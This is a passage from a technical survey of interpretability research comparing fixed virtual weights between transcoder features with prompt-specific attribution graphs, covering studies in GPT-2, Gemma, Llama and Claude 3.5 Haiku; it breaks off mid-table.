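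In the ranking by TWERA, all 20 outputs concerned games, among them Texas Hold'em, billiards, sudoku and ultimate frisbee. Twelve of the 20 inputs were related in some way to games or playing, such as features for board games, explanations of rules and the word "play". The other eight were features for capitalized words or for common tokens such as "of", "in" and the comma.

Ameisen and colleagues concluded that the virtual weights contained a useful signal that interference had hidden. The two game features among the raw outputs support this. In a transcoder with 10 million features, about 2.4 million are in layers 14 to 17. Even if 1,000 of those were about naming games, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them less than 1% of the time.

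The improvement in the TWERA list is weaker evidence, because co-activation alone might have produced it. Features about games are active in text about games, so a ranking without virtual weights could also have put them near the top. A natural control would be to rank the same connections by the activation statistic alone and check whether multiplying by the virtual weight improves the list. The example also covers only one feature and relies on people's judgment of which connections made sense.

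### Small weights with large averages

Ameisen and colleagues also found that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. They took this to mean that TWERA relies heavily on co-activation and does much more than remove large interference weights.

Raw weights can fail to predict average direct attributions, because a source with a tiny weight can contribute a lot on average if it is active often enough. A list sorted by weight would miss such a source. The common-token inputs to the game-name feature may be examples. A feature for "of" could be a real input, since the name of a game often follows "a game of", or it could rank highly mainly because "of" is so common.

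But the mismatch is much weaker evidence about how well virtual weights rank the sources that are active on a given prompt. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 0.01 and is active on a tenth of the target's tokens, while another has a weight of 0.9 and is active on one in 10,000. If both have an activation of 1 whenever they fire, the first contributes 0.001 on average, about 11 times as much as the second, which contributes 0.00009. On a prompt where both are active, though, the second contributes 90 times as much as the first, so the virtual weights rank them correctly.

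Whichever factor varies more across connections will largely determine the order of their product. Sparse features differ enormously in how often they fire together, and many pairs never do, so it isn't surprising that co-activation dominates the average. On a single prompt, frequency no longer matters and only the strength of each active source does. A better test of the raw weight would average each contribution only over tokens where both features are active:

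$$V_{st}\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_s \mid a_s>0,\; a_t>0\big]$$

If this measure ranked connections in nearly the same order as the virtual weight, frequency would explain most of the mismatch with TWERA. Otherwise, the virtual weights would be unreliable even for connections that are in use.

TWERA's heavy dependence on co-activation also limits its usefulness as a replacement. Computing it requires a corpus as well as the weights, and its values would change if the corpus contained more chess and less legal text.

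### Why these averages miss inhibition

Both averages count only tokens where the target is active, so they leave out cases where inhibition turns the target off. Suppose a target receives +5 from its other inputs and has a threshold of zero. A source with activation 2 and a virtual weight of −2 contributes −4, which leaves the target active at 1, so ERA includes the −4. If the virtual weight were −3, the source would contribute −6 and turn the target off, so ERA would include nothing. A source that always turns its target off therefore has an ERA of zero, the same as an unrelated source.

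Inhibition of this kind affects how real models behave. Ameisen and colleagues report that in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. Whatever keeps the "can't answer" features off is part of the reason the model wrongly answers a question about an unfamiliar person.

In the corpus study, co-activation can't show whether a large negative weight between features that never fire together is interference or an inhibitory connection that works every time. Some of the game-name feature's strange connections might also be inhibitory, because the ranking by virtual weight included negative weights as well as positive ones. TWERA would discard a connection that reliably suppressed an unrelated subject, just as it would discard the accidental ones.

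Finding these connections requires working out what the target would have done without the source. In one method, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known and an unknown person, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active on at least one of the prompts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a more general calculation, which subtracts the source's contribution from the target's input and reapplies the target's nonlinearity. In the example with a weight of −3, removing the source would raise the target from 0 to 5, so the source's effect is counted as −5.

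### The researchers' overall assessment

Ameisen and colleagues considered fixed connections a useful addition to attribution graphs, but they mostly found connections between features across all inputs "rather difficult to understand". They had some success in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the inputs to features for harmful requests included features for many specific kinds of harm. Restricting the analysis to addition also gave readable results.

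They gave interference as one likely reason. The other was that virtual weights leave out attention, which neither ERA nor TWERA puts back. They considered calculating a separate set of fixed weights for every attention head, but noted that a researcher would still need to know when each head attends to which token, and that weights for individual heads would miss signals that pass through several heads in turn.

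## Every connection measured in a one-layer model

In a one-layer transformer, no signal can pass through two attention heads in turn, so one set of fixed weights per head covers every route through attention. Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson, from the same Anthropic team, used this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a model small enough that they could write out all its virtual weights, then estimated how much each one affects the model's predictions.

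### The model and its 331 million weights

The transformer has about 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its attention layer has four heads and its MLP has 1,024 neurons. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its context window holds 1,024. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. They left out normalization, so every route through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

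They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for the MLP. It uses a JumpReLU, which sets a preactivation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The model's inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions, each with its own vector, which makes 5,120 possible sources before any feature comes in. The virtual weights fall into six families:

| Family | What the weights connect | Number |
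| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or position to the output scores | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→Features | The current token or position to the features | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | The features to the output scores | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | A token or position that a head attends to, to the output scores | 83.9 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | A token or position that a head attends to, to the features | 83.9 million |
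| QK | Pairs of tokens or positions, setting how much a head attends from one to the other | 104.9 million |

The total is 331,350,016 weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. About 82% of them belong to the three families that involve attention, even though the model has only one attention layer. All the weights together reproduce the original model's output exactly if the transcoder's error on each token is added back. The scores described below leave that error out.

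No weight connects two transcoder features, because all the features are in the same layer. The model therefore has no layer distance, and it can't show how well virtual weights predict attributions between features. It does show what happens when many connections share a small residual stream. Tokens and logits also don't need a transcoder, so badly learned features can't be the cause of an odd connection between two tokens.

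### Effectiveness

Turner and colleagues define a weight's effectiveness as how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether or not the change improves them. They compare the probabilities with and without the weight using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is measured in nats, like the model's loss.

Calculating this exactly for every weight would take far too long, so they use an approximation. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities $p$. If a weight changes the logits by a vector $u$, then for small changes, as *JuDi* (2026) proves,

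$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top}F\,u, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the softmax, and $u^{\top}Fu$ is the probability-weighted variance of the entries of $u$. This variance makes sense as a measure of change because it is zero when the same amount is added to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Effectiveness is half this variance, averaged over tokens.

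The formula becomes simple for a weight $V_{sj}$ from a source $s$ to the logit of one output token $j$. If the source has activation $a_s$, the weight changes only that logit, by $a_s V_{sj}$. The variance is

$$p_j\,(a_s V_{sj})^2 - (p_j\,a_s V_{sj})^2 = p_j(1-p_j)\,a_s^2\,V_{sj}^2$$

and the effectiveness is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,V_{sj}^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

Unlike the raw weight, the average accounts for how often and how strongly the source is active. It also includes the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the target has a probability of one half and is close to zero when the target is nearly certain or nearly impossible. For example, with the same source activation, a weight of 1 into a token with a probability of 0.2 has about 80,000 times the effect of a weight of 2 into a token with a probability of one in a million.

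A source token's activation is 1 where it is the current token and 0 elsewhere. This factor is the same for all the token's outputs, so only $p_j(1-p_j)$ can make their order differ from that of the squared weights.

For a weight into a feature, the calculation computes what the feature's activation would have been without the source, then follows the change through to the logits. It therefore includes inhibition. The QK weights need rougher approximations, one of which assumes that a change in attention never turns a feature on or off. Turner and colleagues averaged the scores over about 537 million tokens of training text.

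Effectiveness is based on older methods for shrinking neural networks. *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018), for example, estimates how much the loss would rise without each parameter and removes the parameters with the smallest estimates. Unlike parameters, virtual weights are products of shared matrices, so editing the original transformer can't remove just one of them.

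### Helpfulness

A weight that changes the output a lot may make it worse. Turner and colleagues therefore also measure helpfulness, the average change in the model's loss when they remove the weight. The weight is helpful if the loss rises and harmful if it falls. Olah and colleagues had used the same measurement in their toy models.

The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. For a weight that contributes $x = a_s V_{sj}$ to the logit of token $j$, removing it changes the loss by exactly

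$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-x})\big) + x\,\mathbf{1}(j\ \text{is the next token})$$

Expanding this for small contributions shows how the two measures are related:

$$\Delta\ell \approx x\,\big(\mathbf{1}(j\ \text{is the next token}) - p_j\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_j(1-p_j)\,x^2$$

The effectiveness is the last term averaged over tokens. The first term compares how often the target follows with how often the model predicts it. If training could adjust every virtual weight separately, it would push the first term's average to zero, and every weight into a logit would be helpful if it had any effect. But the 331 million virtual weights depend on only 2.9 million parameters, so getting some weights right means leaving errors in others. Incomplete training may also cause some of the harm, since the loss was still falling when the run ended.

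It takes a lot of data to tell whether a weight helps or hurts overall, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues measured this for the weights in their worked examples and for random samples of the rest.

### From "IN" to "utions"

In one worked example, the model has read the word ACETYLCHOLINE as far as "IN" and should predict "E". The direct route from the current token and position adds most to " Mrs", the attention route adds most to "ely", and the MLP route adds most to "ATION". "E" still scores well overall because all three routes add a fair amount to it.

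The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. By the exact formula above, removing this weight would lower the loss every time "IN" appears. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Since the weight is the largest from "IN", the whole difference must come from how improbable "utions" is.

Ranking the same weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalized endings that could plausibly come next. Part of this improvement is automatic, because multiplying by $p_j(1-p_j)$ moves plausible tokens up the list whatever the weights are. The top few weights are also in largely the same order as when ranked by helpfulness, which is stronger evidence.

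The virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" predicts the corresponding attribution perfectly. The source's activation is always 1 and there is no normalization, so the direct contribution equals the weight whenever "IN" is the current token. But the attribution is no more useful than the weight. Ameisen and colleagues weight each output token by its probability when they measure how much a node in an attribution graph influences the output, so a connection to "utions" would have almost no measured influence. Even if virtual weights and attributions agreed completely, the strongest connections might not matter to the model's behavior.

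In other cases, the raw weights are good enough. Turner and colleagues describe a feature for Chinese text whose largest positive weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as " European" and " fran". Ranking these connections by effectiveness instead of raw weight barely changes the list.

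A third feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest raw weights lead to tokens in Arabic script, and ranking by effectiveness moves those down. But many harmful weights remain among the helpful ones, even fairly high in the new ranking.

### The newline feature

The newline feature mentioned earlier fires strongly only on newlines, yet its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Its 50 strongest activations all come from repetitive blocks of declarations in code, such as the lists of class members common in Java and C#.

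The direct weight from the newline token is small and far down the list, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. A reader with only this list would probably conclude that the feature depends on how far into the text a token is.

But the position input that arrives through attention almost cancels the direct one. Turner and colleagues measured both at every token of 271 texts: the 31 with the strongest activations, 120 others in which the feature was active, and 120 chosen at random. For each one-unit rise in the direct input, the input through attention fell by 0.993 units on average ($r^2$ = 0.912). The remainder is never more than about 30% of the input that the feature needs to activate.

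The feature gets most of its information about when to fire through attention to other tokens, such as "public" and ");", which indicate the right kind of code. Newlines and other whitespace attend to similar tokens and receive similar amounts of input from them. The negative direct weights then make it harder for whitespace to activate the feature, so usually only newlines do.

Effectiveness and helpfulness both rank the newline and whitespace weights highest. Frequency may explain part of this, because each position occurs only once in a sequence of 1,024 tokens and newlines are much more common. Both measures also remove one weight at a time, so neither directly shows that two sets of weights cancel. Turner and colleagues found the cancellation by adding up the inputs on actual text. A list of direct weights can't show it, because one of the two canceling contributions passes through attention,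 but the attributions on a prompt include both.

### The weights as a whole

The weights from "IN" vary much less than their effectiveness. Their median size is about a third of the largest, whereas the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the highest, and the full range of effectiveness covers ten orders of magnitude. Squaring the weights would only put the median at about a ninth of the maximum, so most of the spread in effectiveness must come from the probability of the target, just as co-activation accounts for much of the ordering by TWERA. The distribution also has no gap separating weights that matter from weights that don't.

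Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six families, with extra ones from the extremes, to see how effectiveness relates to helpfulness across the whole model. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, and the most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. When they ranked the sample by raw weight, only some of the families had a similar gap. Some association between effectiveness and helpfulness is built in, because effectiveness is one of the terms in the expansion of helpfulness.

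They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had kept out of training:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

The complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens. Removing 85% of the weights raises the loss by about 1.4% of that difference. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every level of pruning. The same was true within each family, except for the negative weights from features to logits. Discarding small virtual weights to simplify a model therefore removes many that the model uses.

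But this kind of pruning badly hurt performance when it left only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters.

Turner and colleagues also measured helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6% were helpful, about 13% had no effect and the rest were harmful. The 47.6% means little on its own, because random noise around zero would also make about half the weights helpful. But tens of percent were still helpful when the researchers counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The helpful weights also had much larger effects, totaling about 13 times those of the harmful ones.

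Most of the benefit comes from a small fraction of the weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43% of them (about 8 million in the full model) would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% (about 45 million) would preserve 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage. Even 8 million is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, although people might find the virtual weights easier to interpret.

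### Effectiveness and average attribution

Effectiveness takes too much compute to calculate for all the connections in a frontier model, and helpfulness takes even more. The averages that need less compute would be good substitutes if they ranked weights in much the same way. Turner and colleagues plotted effectiveness against expected attribution for roughly 27,000 weights and found the two quite similar. They don't think a more precise score would make much difference.

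This supports using averages of attributions to find the weights that affect a model's output. It supports the original ERA less strongly, because the comparison used a version adapted to include inhibition. For weights into logits and QK weights, that version also used gradients and did not require the target to be active. TWERA is already in use on larger models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that TWERA modestly helped an AI model predict which of several similar features would change a response.

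Like ERA and TWERA, effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over a corpus, so they can misrank connections for a particular prompt. Effectiveness squares each contribution, so rare but strong contributions count for more than they do in ERA. Even so, if the target has the same probability throughout, a weight that contributes 1 to a logit on one token in 10,000 only ties with a weight that contributes 0.01 on every token.

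### Whether a better score would help

Turner and colleagues suspect that no method of scoring weights would produce a much sparser model, because so many weights are helpful. They think it would be more promising to change the units that the weights connect. For example, the model might group tokens by language or part of speech. A few connections between such groups could then replace many thousands between individual tokens.

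*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that better scores could still help. It rebuilds the harder toy model of Olah and colleagues and points out that removing one weight at a time misses effects that appear only when several weights are absent together. Its method instead learns to rank the weights by importance. At each training step, the method picks a random number *k*, mostly suppresses all but the *k* highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the resulting loss.

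When Arora and colleagues kept only the top-ranked weights, their best ordering gave lower losses than ranking by raw weight, ERA or TWERA. At some sizes, the pruned model did better than the complete one because pruning had removed harmful weights. But they did not test the effectiveness score. Their toy model also has only 16,384 virtual weights and learns to imitate a circuit with about 200 real connections, so a sparse solution exists. Nobody knows whether the language model has a sparse solution in terms of tokens and transcoder features.

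## Fixed connections and prompt graphs compared side by side

Researchers can compare the virtual weights between features to attributions on real prompts only in a model with more than one layer. They have compared the two in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B (a 26-layer open model from Google) and Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly by eye and for a few features or one narrow task.

### Nine blind case studies

The semicolon feature was one of nine that Dunefsky and colleagues tried to interpret without reading any text that activated them. They chose the features at random from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small.

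Many first-layer features respond to a single token, so knowing which ones were active on a prompt nearly revealed its text and made the task too easy. In seven of the nine studies, the researchers therefore ignored all prompt-specific information about the first layer. They could still follow an attribution to a feature in a middle layer, but to find out what that feature responds to, they had to trace its largest virtual weights back to first-layer features and check which tokens in the vocabulary matched those best.

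This worked well for a feature that responds to the word "All". On one prompt, almost all of its input came from the current token. The largest contribution from an earlier token was 0.23, compared with 3.5 for the top contributor. The two largest contributors were features in the two layers just before it, and the strongest virtual weights into those two came from first-layer features that matched "All", with and without a leading space. The same two features were the largest contributors on a second prompt, and the feature's strongest examples in the dataset confirmed that it responds to "All".

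The researchers counted five of their nine guesses as successes, including a correct guess that one feature would be largely uninterpretable. They counted two others as mostly successful and two as failures. In one of the mostly successful cases, the main contributor had large virtual weights from features for "captured" and "catch" as well as "caught", so the researchers expected the target to fire on past-tense synonyms of "catch". Its top examples contained only "caught". For another feature, they guessed "biology" as a subject of study, but the feature also fires on chemistry, psychology and economics.

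The researchers' other failure was on a feature that got most of its input from earlier tokens. They followed the fixed weights through the attention heads to words such as "estimated" and "total", and guessed that the feature responded to phrases like "with a total estimated". That guess fit many of the strongest examples but few of the weaker ones. They noted that connections through attention were generally harder to interpret.

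The transcoder weights could only partly reveal how much more strongly the "caught" feature activates on "He was caught" than on "He caught the ball". In the original model, the activations were 19.97 and 0.81, respectively. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, they were 16.45 and 9.00.

As in the semicolon study, the researchers always used attributions on real prompts to choose which weights to read, so the success rate overstates how well the weights would do alone. Some of the agreement between prompts was also automatic, because the strongest connections through a given attention head are the same on every prompt. This explains why, when the researchers traced two prompts for a feature that fires on phrases like "said in an interview", they found the same first-layer features behind one of the heads. It is more informative that this head made a large contribution on both prompts,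 from a token three positions back.

### The greater-than circuit

GPT-2 small tends to continue "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. Other researchers had already traced this behavior largely to the MLP in layer 10 (counting from zero). For one such prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the important layer 10 features received input from earlier features through a single attention head in layer 9.

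They then ran 100 versions of the sentence, one for each two-digit ending of the first year, and selected the layer 10 features whose activations varied most. On these prompts, the largest inputs through the head came from first-layer features that respond to two-digit numbers.

Next they ignored the prompts and calculated the fixed weight through that head, $W_{OV}\,d_s \cdot e_t$, for every first-layer feature. The strongest connections again came from features with two-digit numbers among their best-matching tokens. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so a random list of ten tokens would contain one about 2% of the time. The researchers found the match somewhat unexpected.

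The weights also contained more detail about the task. For three of the layer 10 features, the researchers used the fixed connections to score how strongly each starting year should activate the feature. The scores were highest for years where the feature raises the probability of later years and lowers that of earlier ones, which is what the task requires. This shows that each feature's input weights are consistent with its output weights, but it doesn't test either against attributions.

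The match for two-digit numbers is the closest of the 2024 results to a direct comparison of fixed and prompt-specific connections. However, the head and the target features were already known from the prompts, and all 100 prompts were nearly the same sentence. Without the prompts, a researcher would have had to search the fixed weights of every head in every layer.

### Describing features from their weights

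Golimblevskaia and colleagues wanted to reduce this dependence on prompts. Their method, WeightLens, describes each feature by a list of tokens that should activate it. It starts with the first layer and works upward, using three steps for each feature:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens whose scores are outliers.
2. Calculate the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keep the outliers, and add the tokens already listed for those features.
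3. Run the model on each candidate token by itself, and discard the tokens that don't activate the feature.

An outlier is a weight with a high z-score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations. The threshold for tokens is 4 in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The threshold for connections between features is 3.

The two kinds of threshold let through very different numbers of accidental connections. If the weights were normally distributed noise, about one or two of GPT-2's tokens would pass by chance, and about one of Gemma's roughly 256,000. A threshold of 3 is much looser. Gemma's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so about 22 features from each earlier layer would pass on the positive side alone. A feature in layer 20 would collect more than 400 accidental inputs, each with its own list of tokens.

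The third step, running the model on the candidate tokens, is therefore essential for filtering out unrelated connections. For example, one feature in layer 21 of Gemma responds mainly to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but one of its strongest virtual weights comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that without this check, wrong tokens would pass from each layer's descriptions to the next and quickly ruin them.

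The check assumes that a token that characterizes a feature will activate it in any context, or with none. Many features depend on context, and WeightLens is not meant to describe them.

### Two features for "all" in Gemma

Golimblevskaia and colleagues also compared the virtual weights with the attribution graph for feature 8684 in layer 20 (L20F8684), which fires on variants of the word "all". They built the graph with circuit-tracer for the prompt "The team completed all".

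Two earlier features, L18F8684 and L16F4888, are strong inputs in both the weights and the graph. The weights and the graph also both contain a link from the first-layer feature L0F1735 to L18F8684. In addition, the graph contains edges that depend on the earlier words of the prompt.

The token connections agree for one of the "all" features but not for the other:

| Target feature | Tokens with the largest fixed weights | Largest inputs on the prompt |
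| --- | --- | --- |
| L20F8684 | "Penh", "Gaulle", "Permanente" | Embedding of "all" (+8.91), L18F8684 (+8.03) |
| L18F8684 | "All", "all", "ALL" | Embedding of "all" (+60.67), L0F1735 (+8.39) |

"Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente" are unrelated to "all", and L20F8684 doesn't activate on them. The feature's token weights alone don't reveal what it does, even though its largest single input on the prompt is the embedding of "all".

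This mismatch has two possible causes. "Penh" may have a larger weight than "all", but it contributes nothing to a sentence that doesn't contain it, so "all" could still produce the largest input with a moderate weight. Attention may also have carried part of the +8.91, and the fixed token weight doesn't include that part.

WeightLens can still find the right description in this case because L20F8684 inherits candidate tokens from L18F8684. The virtual weight between the two features is extremely strong, and L18F8684 clearly responds to "all".

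The example also helps explain why looking up tokens worked better in GPT-2. Dunefsky and colleagues mostly did this for first-layer features, which read the residual stream after a single attention layer, when it contains little besides the embeddings and that layer's output. By layer 20 of Gemma, 20 MLPs and 21 attention layers have written to the stream. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because the token weights of L18F8684 are easy to read.

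This example uses one prompt and a feature for a single common word, the case where fixed connections are most likely to work. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the same links would appear in every context containing "all". They present the overlap as support for their assumption that outlier weights tend to carry over between contexts.

### A connection that the weights can't settle

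One connection to feature L3F9607 in Gemma seemed plausible but failed the check. L3F9607 did not activate when Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran the model on the words "plots" and "plotted" alone, even though one of its strongest virtual weights comes from a layer 2 feature that fires on those words. The connection seemed plausible because the published label for L3F9607 describes Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib.

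The token "receptor" passed, although it has no obvious connection to plotting. It has a large direct weight into the feature, activates the feature by itself, and often appears in the texts that activate the feature most. The final description therefore covers only part of what L3F9607 does.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues list this as a false negative and conclude that they can't tell whether the link from the "plots" feature is meaningful without looking at real inputs. The "plots" feature may contribute in every matplotlib script but not be enough to activate L3F9607 without other signs of code. The link may also be interference. An attribution graph for a script that contains "plots" could distinguish the two by showing whether the link contributes when L3F9607 is active.

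### How many features pass

WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

The descriptions that passed were often good. Golimblevskaia and colleagues had an AI model score both these descriptions and ones based on the texts that activate each feature most, for about 250 features per layer of Gemma. WeightLens descriptions generally scored higher on whether text written to fit them activates the feature, but lower on purity, which measures whether the feature fires mainly on what the description covers. The weights therefore tend to identify some inputs that activate the feature but miss others.

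The activation-based methods also produced poor descriptions for features without a validated description. Some of the failures may therefore occur because the features are hard to describe by any method, rather than because of a problem specific to weights.

The share of validated features drops in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama and partly recovers later. It is lowest in layer 12 of Gemma, where most features are hard to describe because they respond to very specific patterns that depend on context. This is true even though only about six features are active there on an average token, compared with 70 to 88 in the first eight layers. By layer 21, many features again respond to particular tokens and promote a predictable next word, such as "for" after "apologize".

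GPT-2 shows no such dip. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that rotary position embedding, which Gemma and Llama use and GPT-2 doesn't, explains the difference. It encodes a token's position by rotating the vectors that determine where an attention head attends, and they think this introduces extra nonlinearity. They did not test this explanation. The models also differ in size and training data, and their transcoders came from three different groups, so the percentages don't necessarily show that GPT-2's own connections are easier to predict.

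WeightLens tests whether a token activates a feature. None of these percentages measures rank agreement, meaning whether the feature's largest virtual weights are also its largest attributions. A feature can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Suppose a target needs an input of 5 to activate. On every prompt where it fires, a source for "plots" contributes 4, more than any other source, and the surrounding code contributes another 3. The virtual weight correctly identifies the strongest input, but "plots" fails the check because it contributes less than 5 on its own. Suppose a different token gives the target 1 through a virtual weight and 9 through attention. This token passes, although the virtual weight accounts for only a tenth of its contribution.

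Running the model on one token also creates unusual conditions for attention. Each head has to put all its attention on that token, or split it between the token and a start-of-text marker if the model uses one. In ordinary text, the same head may barely attend to its own position.

The percentages are therefore a proxy that estimates how often outlier weights lead to at least one token that reliably activates a feature, among features simple enough to have such a token.

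### Addition

Ameisen and colleagues found much clearer agreement when they studied only addition. They began with an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "calc: 36+59=", in which some features estimate the size of the answer with varying precision and others compute its last digit, 5. These routes combine to give 95.

The graph includes what the researchers call lookup-table features. One fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Such intermediate features are necessary because of how inputs add up. If the attention patterns stay the same, the two numbers make separate contributions to a feature at the equals sign, so its preactivation has the form

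$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature fires on 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. A feature that fires whenever the sum is 5 would therefore also fire on 1+3 or 2+4, which means the model can't compute a general sum in one step.

To see whether the same structure holds beyond 36+59, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. They looked at the virtual weights among features that were active on at least 10 of these problems. They also plotted each feature's activity over the 100 by 100 grid of problems. Within this task, the plot completely describes what the feature does, so a reader can check whether a connection makes sense.

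Most of the fixed connections follow the same pattern as the prompt graph for 36+59, but they cover many more problems. Features that detect one of the numbers feed lookup-table features, which feed features for the sum. Some features also connect directly to the output. For example, the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 promotes numbers ending in 5, and features for a rough size promote numbers in the right range.

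Narrowing the domain helps mainly by leaving far fewer chances for accidental connections. The researchers' interactive map of addition in their 18-layer model covers 2,931 features, which form at most 4.3 million pairs. If the map uses their largest transcoder for that model, each target has about 3,400 times fewer candidate inputs than in the full dictionary, and the random-vector model predicts that the number of large accidental weights falls by the same factor.

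For a fixed connection to predict attributions on prompts from a domain, the features at both ends need to belong to that domain. The addition map and the co-activation study both began with features from addition prompts. In the addition map, the features they connect to are also active in arithmetic. The co-activation study instead followed connections to the whole dictionary and found many large weights that were never used.

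The fixed format of the prompts probably helps too. Every problem has the same symbols in the same order, so the attention heads are likely to behave similarly each time. The information a head carries from one number to the equals sign would then be nearly a fixed function of that number, as the formula for $h(a,b)$ assumes. This is much less likely on ordinary text.

Features are selected one at a time, so some pairs may never be active together. A feature for sums ending in 94 can't fire on the same problem as the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9, so a large weight between them would be either interference or inhibition. Such cases are easy to spot in the plots. The cutoff of 10 problems also excludes some genuine features. Only six of the 10,000 problems add up to 5, so a feature for exactly that sum would not qualify.

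The study shows that virtual weights can reproduce the structure of a prompt graph and extend it to related prompts, once activations have narrowed down the features. But the comparison is qualitative. It depends on whether connections make sense to a reader and doesn't measure how often the largest weight into a feature was also the largest attribution on the 10,000 problems.

### The missing rank correlation

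A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that reports a rank correlation between raw virtual weights and the edges of attribution graphs for individual prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.72 between a source feature's influence on other features in the attribution graph and the effect of switching the source off in the original model, but both quantities are specific to a prompt. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* plots the size of raw weights against helpfulness, not against attributions on a prompt.

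Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* comes closer to testing whether a fixed list of connections can predict what a feature does on a particular prompt. It describes two features that fire on the word "green" and promote similar tokens. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer to a question about the color of grass from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect on that answer.

The two features' strongest downstream connections, ranked by TWERA, explain the difference. The feature that mattered connects to features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects to features for the numerical color codes used in web pages. The researchers therefore predicted that this second feature would matter for a question about the code for green, and inhibiting it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

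They repeated the comparison with 10 groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt, and an AI model ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, the correct feature's rank was 0.457 when the AI model saw only the texts that activate each feature. Adding the downstream connections improved it to 0.381. Ten groups is a small sample. The experiment also did not include a ranking by raw virtual weight, so the improvement could come mostly from the co-activation statistics in TWERA.

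The missing measurement should be feasible for open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and attribution graphs, lists several implementations of the graph method, including circuit-tracer and a separate library from the research group EleutherAI. According to Neuronpedia, the company Goodfire has used such graphs to study the greater-than circuit in GPT-2. That circuit would make a good first test because its fixed connections already looked promising.

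A researcher could rescale the decoder vectors to a common length, calculate the Spearman correlation across all active sources at a target's token without pruning, and average it over many targets and prompts. A top-*k* overlap that includes inactive sources would show how many of a target's largest virtual weights go unused on a typical prompt.

Repeating the comparison with only the direct part of each edge would show whether any disagreement comes from attention or from differences in how strongly the sources are active.

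## How much arrives through attention

Virtual weights leave out every route through attention heads. Those routes contain fixed weights too, but the prompt's attention patterns determine how much each route contributes.

### The paths inside an edge

Ameisen and colleagues write an edge as a sum over all the paths from the source to the target. Each head on a path multiplies the signal by its attention $\alpha$ and its output-value matrix $W_{OV}$. Leaving normalization aside, a path through $m$ heads contributes

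$$a_s\,(\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_m)\,\big(W_{OV}^{(m)}\cdots W_{OV}^{(1)}\,d_s\cdot e_t\big)$$

The last factor is the same on every prompt. If the path passes through no heads, this factor is the virtual weight.

Suppose a source with activation 2 feeds a target at the same token, and there are two heads between them, G in an earlier layer and H in a later one:

| Path | Fixed weight | Attention, first prompt | Contribution | Attention, second prompt | Contribution |
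| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0.5 | | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
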